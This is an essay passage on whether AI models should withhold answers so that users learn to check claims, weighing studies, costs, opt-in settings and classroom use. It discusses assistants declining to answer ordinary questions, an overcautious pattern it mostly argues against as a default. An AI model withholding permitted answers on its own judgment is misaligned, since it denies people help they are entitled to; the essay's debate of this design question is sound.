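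Many people would object to an assistant that made them work for answers. If an adult asks whether a headline is true, an assistant that could answer but doesn't is treating her like a pupil. She may be in a hurry, she may already be good at checking claims, or she may prefer to spend her effort on learning something else. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some people may prefer an assistant that scores badly on their tests, and they advise developers not to treat the scores as a target.

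Conversations with the search copilot lasted about three minutes. If she checked five claims a week and had a three-minute lesson each time, she would spend 13 hours a year on lessons, more than twice the length of the course in Lincoln. That might be worthwhile if the lessons worked, but nobody has shown that they do, so it is hard to justify overriding what people want.

People want different things at different times. Someone may want to learn to check claims herself and still take the quick answer every time, just as a person learning Spanish may turn on the English subtitles after a long day. Each choice is sensible on its own, because skipping one lesson makes almost no difference, but after a few years of such choices she still can't check claims herself. An assistant that only responds to what she asks for in the moment will never help her learn that skill.

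I find this reply convincing as an argument that an assistant should let people commit themselves in advance, but it doesn't show that a company should decide for them. The company can't tell who wants to learn to check claims and who just wants to know whether a headline is true. Instead, a user could tell her assistant when she sets it up to let her try first on one claim in five. At five claims a week, this would take about two and a half hours a year. She should still be able to skip a lesson when she needs the answer quickly, particularly if the claim is about a medicine.

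Bink and colleagues defend their copilot on similar grounds. They distinguish "nudging", which steers people by changing how their options are presented, from "boosting", which improves people's abilities and leaves their options alone, and they consider boosting more respectful. Their copilot fits the description of boosting reasonably well because people could ignore it and use the search results next to it. The same refusal to answer would be much more intrusive in a chatbot used instead of a search engine.

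### Defaults and schools

A setting that people must find and switch on will mostly attract those who already care about checking, and those who would gain most from practice may never use it. Voluntary education often has this problem. Shao and colleagues found a possible sign of it in a comparison of 19 countries. Claude taught about equally often everywhere, but users in countries whose governments were better prepared for AI more often asked it to help them understand things, while users elsewhere more often just took the output. With so few countries, many other differences between them could explain this.

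Defaults apply to every user, so they should ask for very little effort. A company could reasonably have its assistant give the verdict and the evidence first, then add one check that the user can do or ignore, as in the example about Google's summaries. Nobody has to wait for an answer, and the company doesn't have to guess who wants a lesson. But most people will ignore the suggestion, and those who read it may not learn anything from it. Still, it adds only a sentence to the response. Withholding the answer by default would ask far more of users and would probably send many of them to a competitor.

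The assistant could also offer the stronger setting at a well-chosen moment. For example, after someone asks about her tenth suspicious photograph, it might ask once whether she would like to learn to trace them herself. If she declines, it should drop the subject.

Schools are the best place for an assistant that requires effort, because pupils are there to learn and a teacher already decides when they may use a calculator. Unlike a study mode, she can also notice that a pupil is stuck, give him an easier claim and take the assistant away for the last ten minutes. Results from the guarded tutor in the Turkish trial suggest that withholding answers in class need not harm exam scores.

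Even in schools, a setting that makes the assistant give hints won't do much by itself. A pupil who is tired of hints can get the answer from an ordinary chatbot in another tab or on a phone. Schools can block some of this during lessons but hardly any of it at home. Teachers would do better to use the assistant for practice in class and grade what pupils can do with a browser and no assistant, so that copying an answer the night before won't help their grade.
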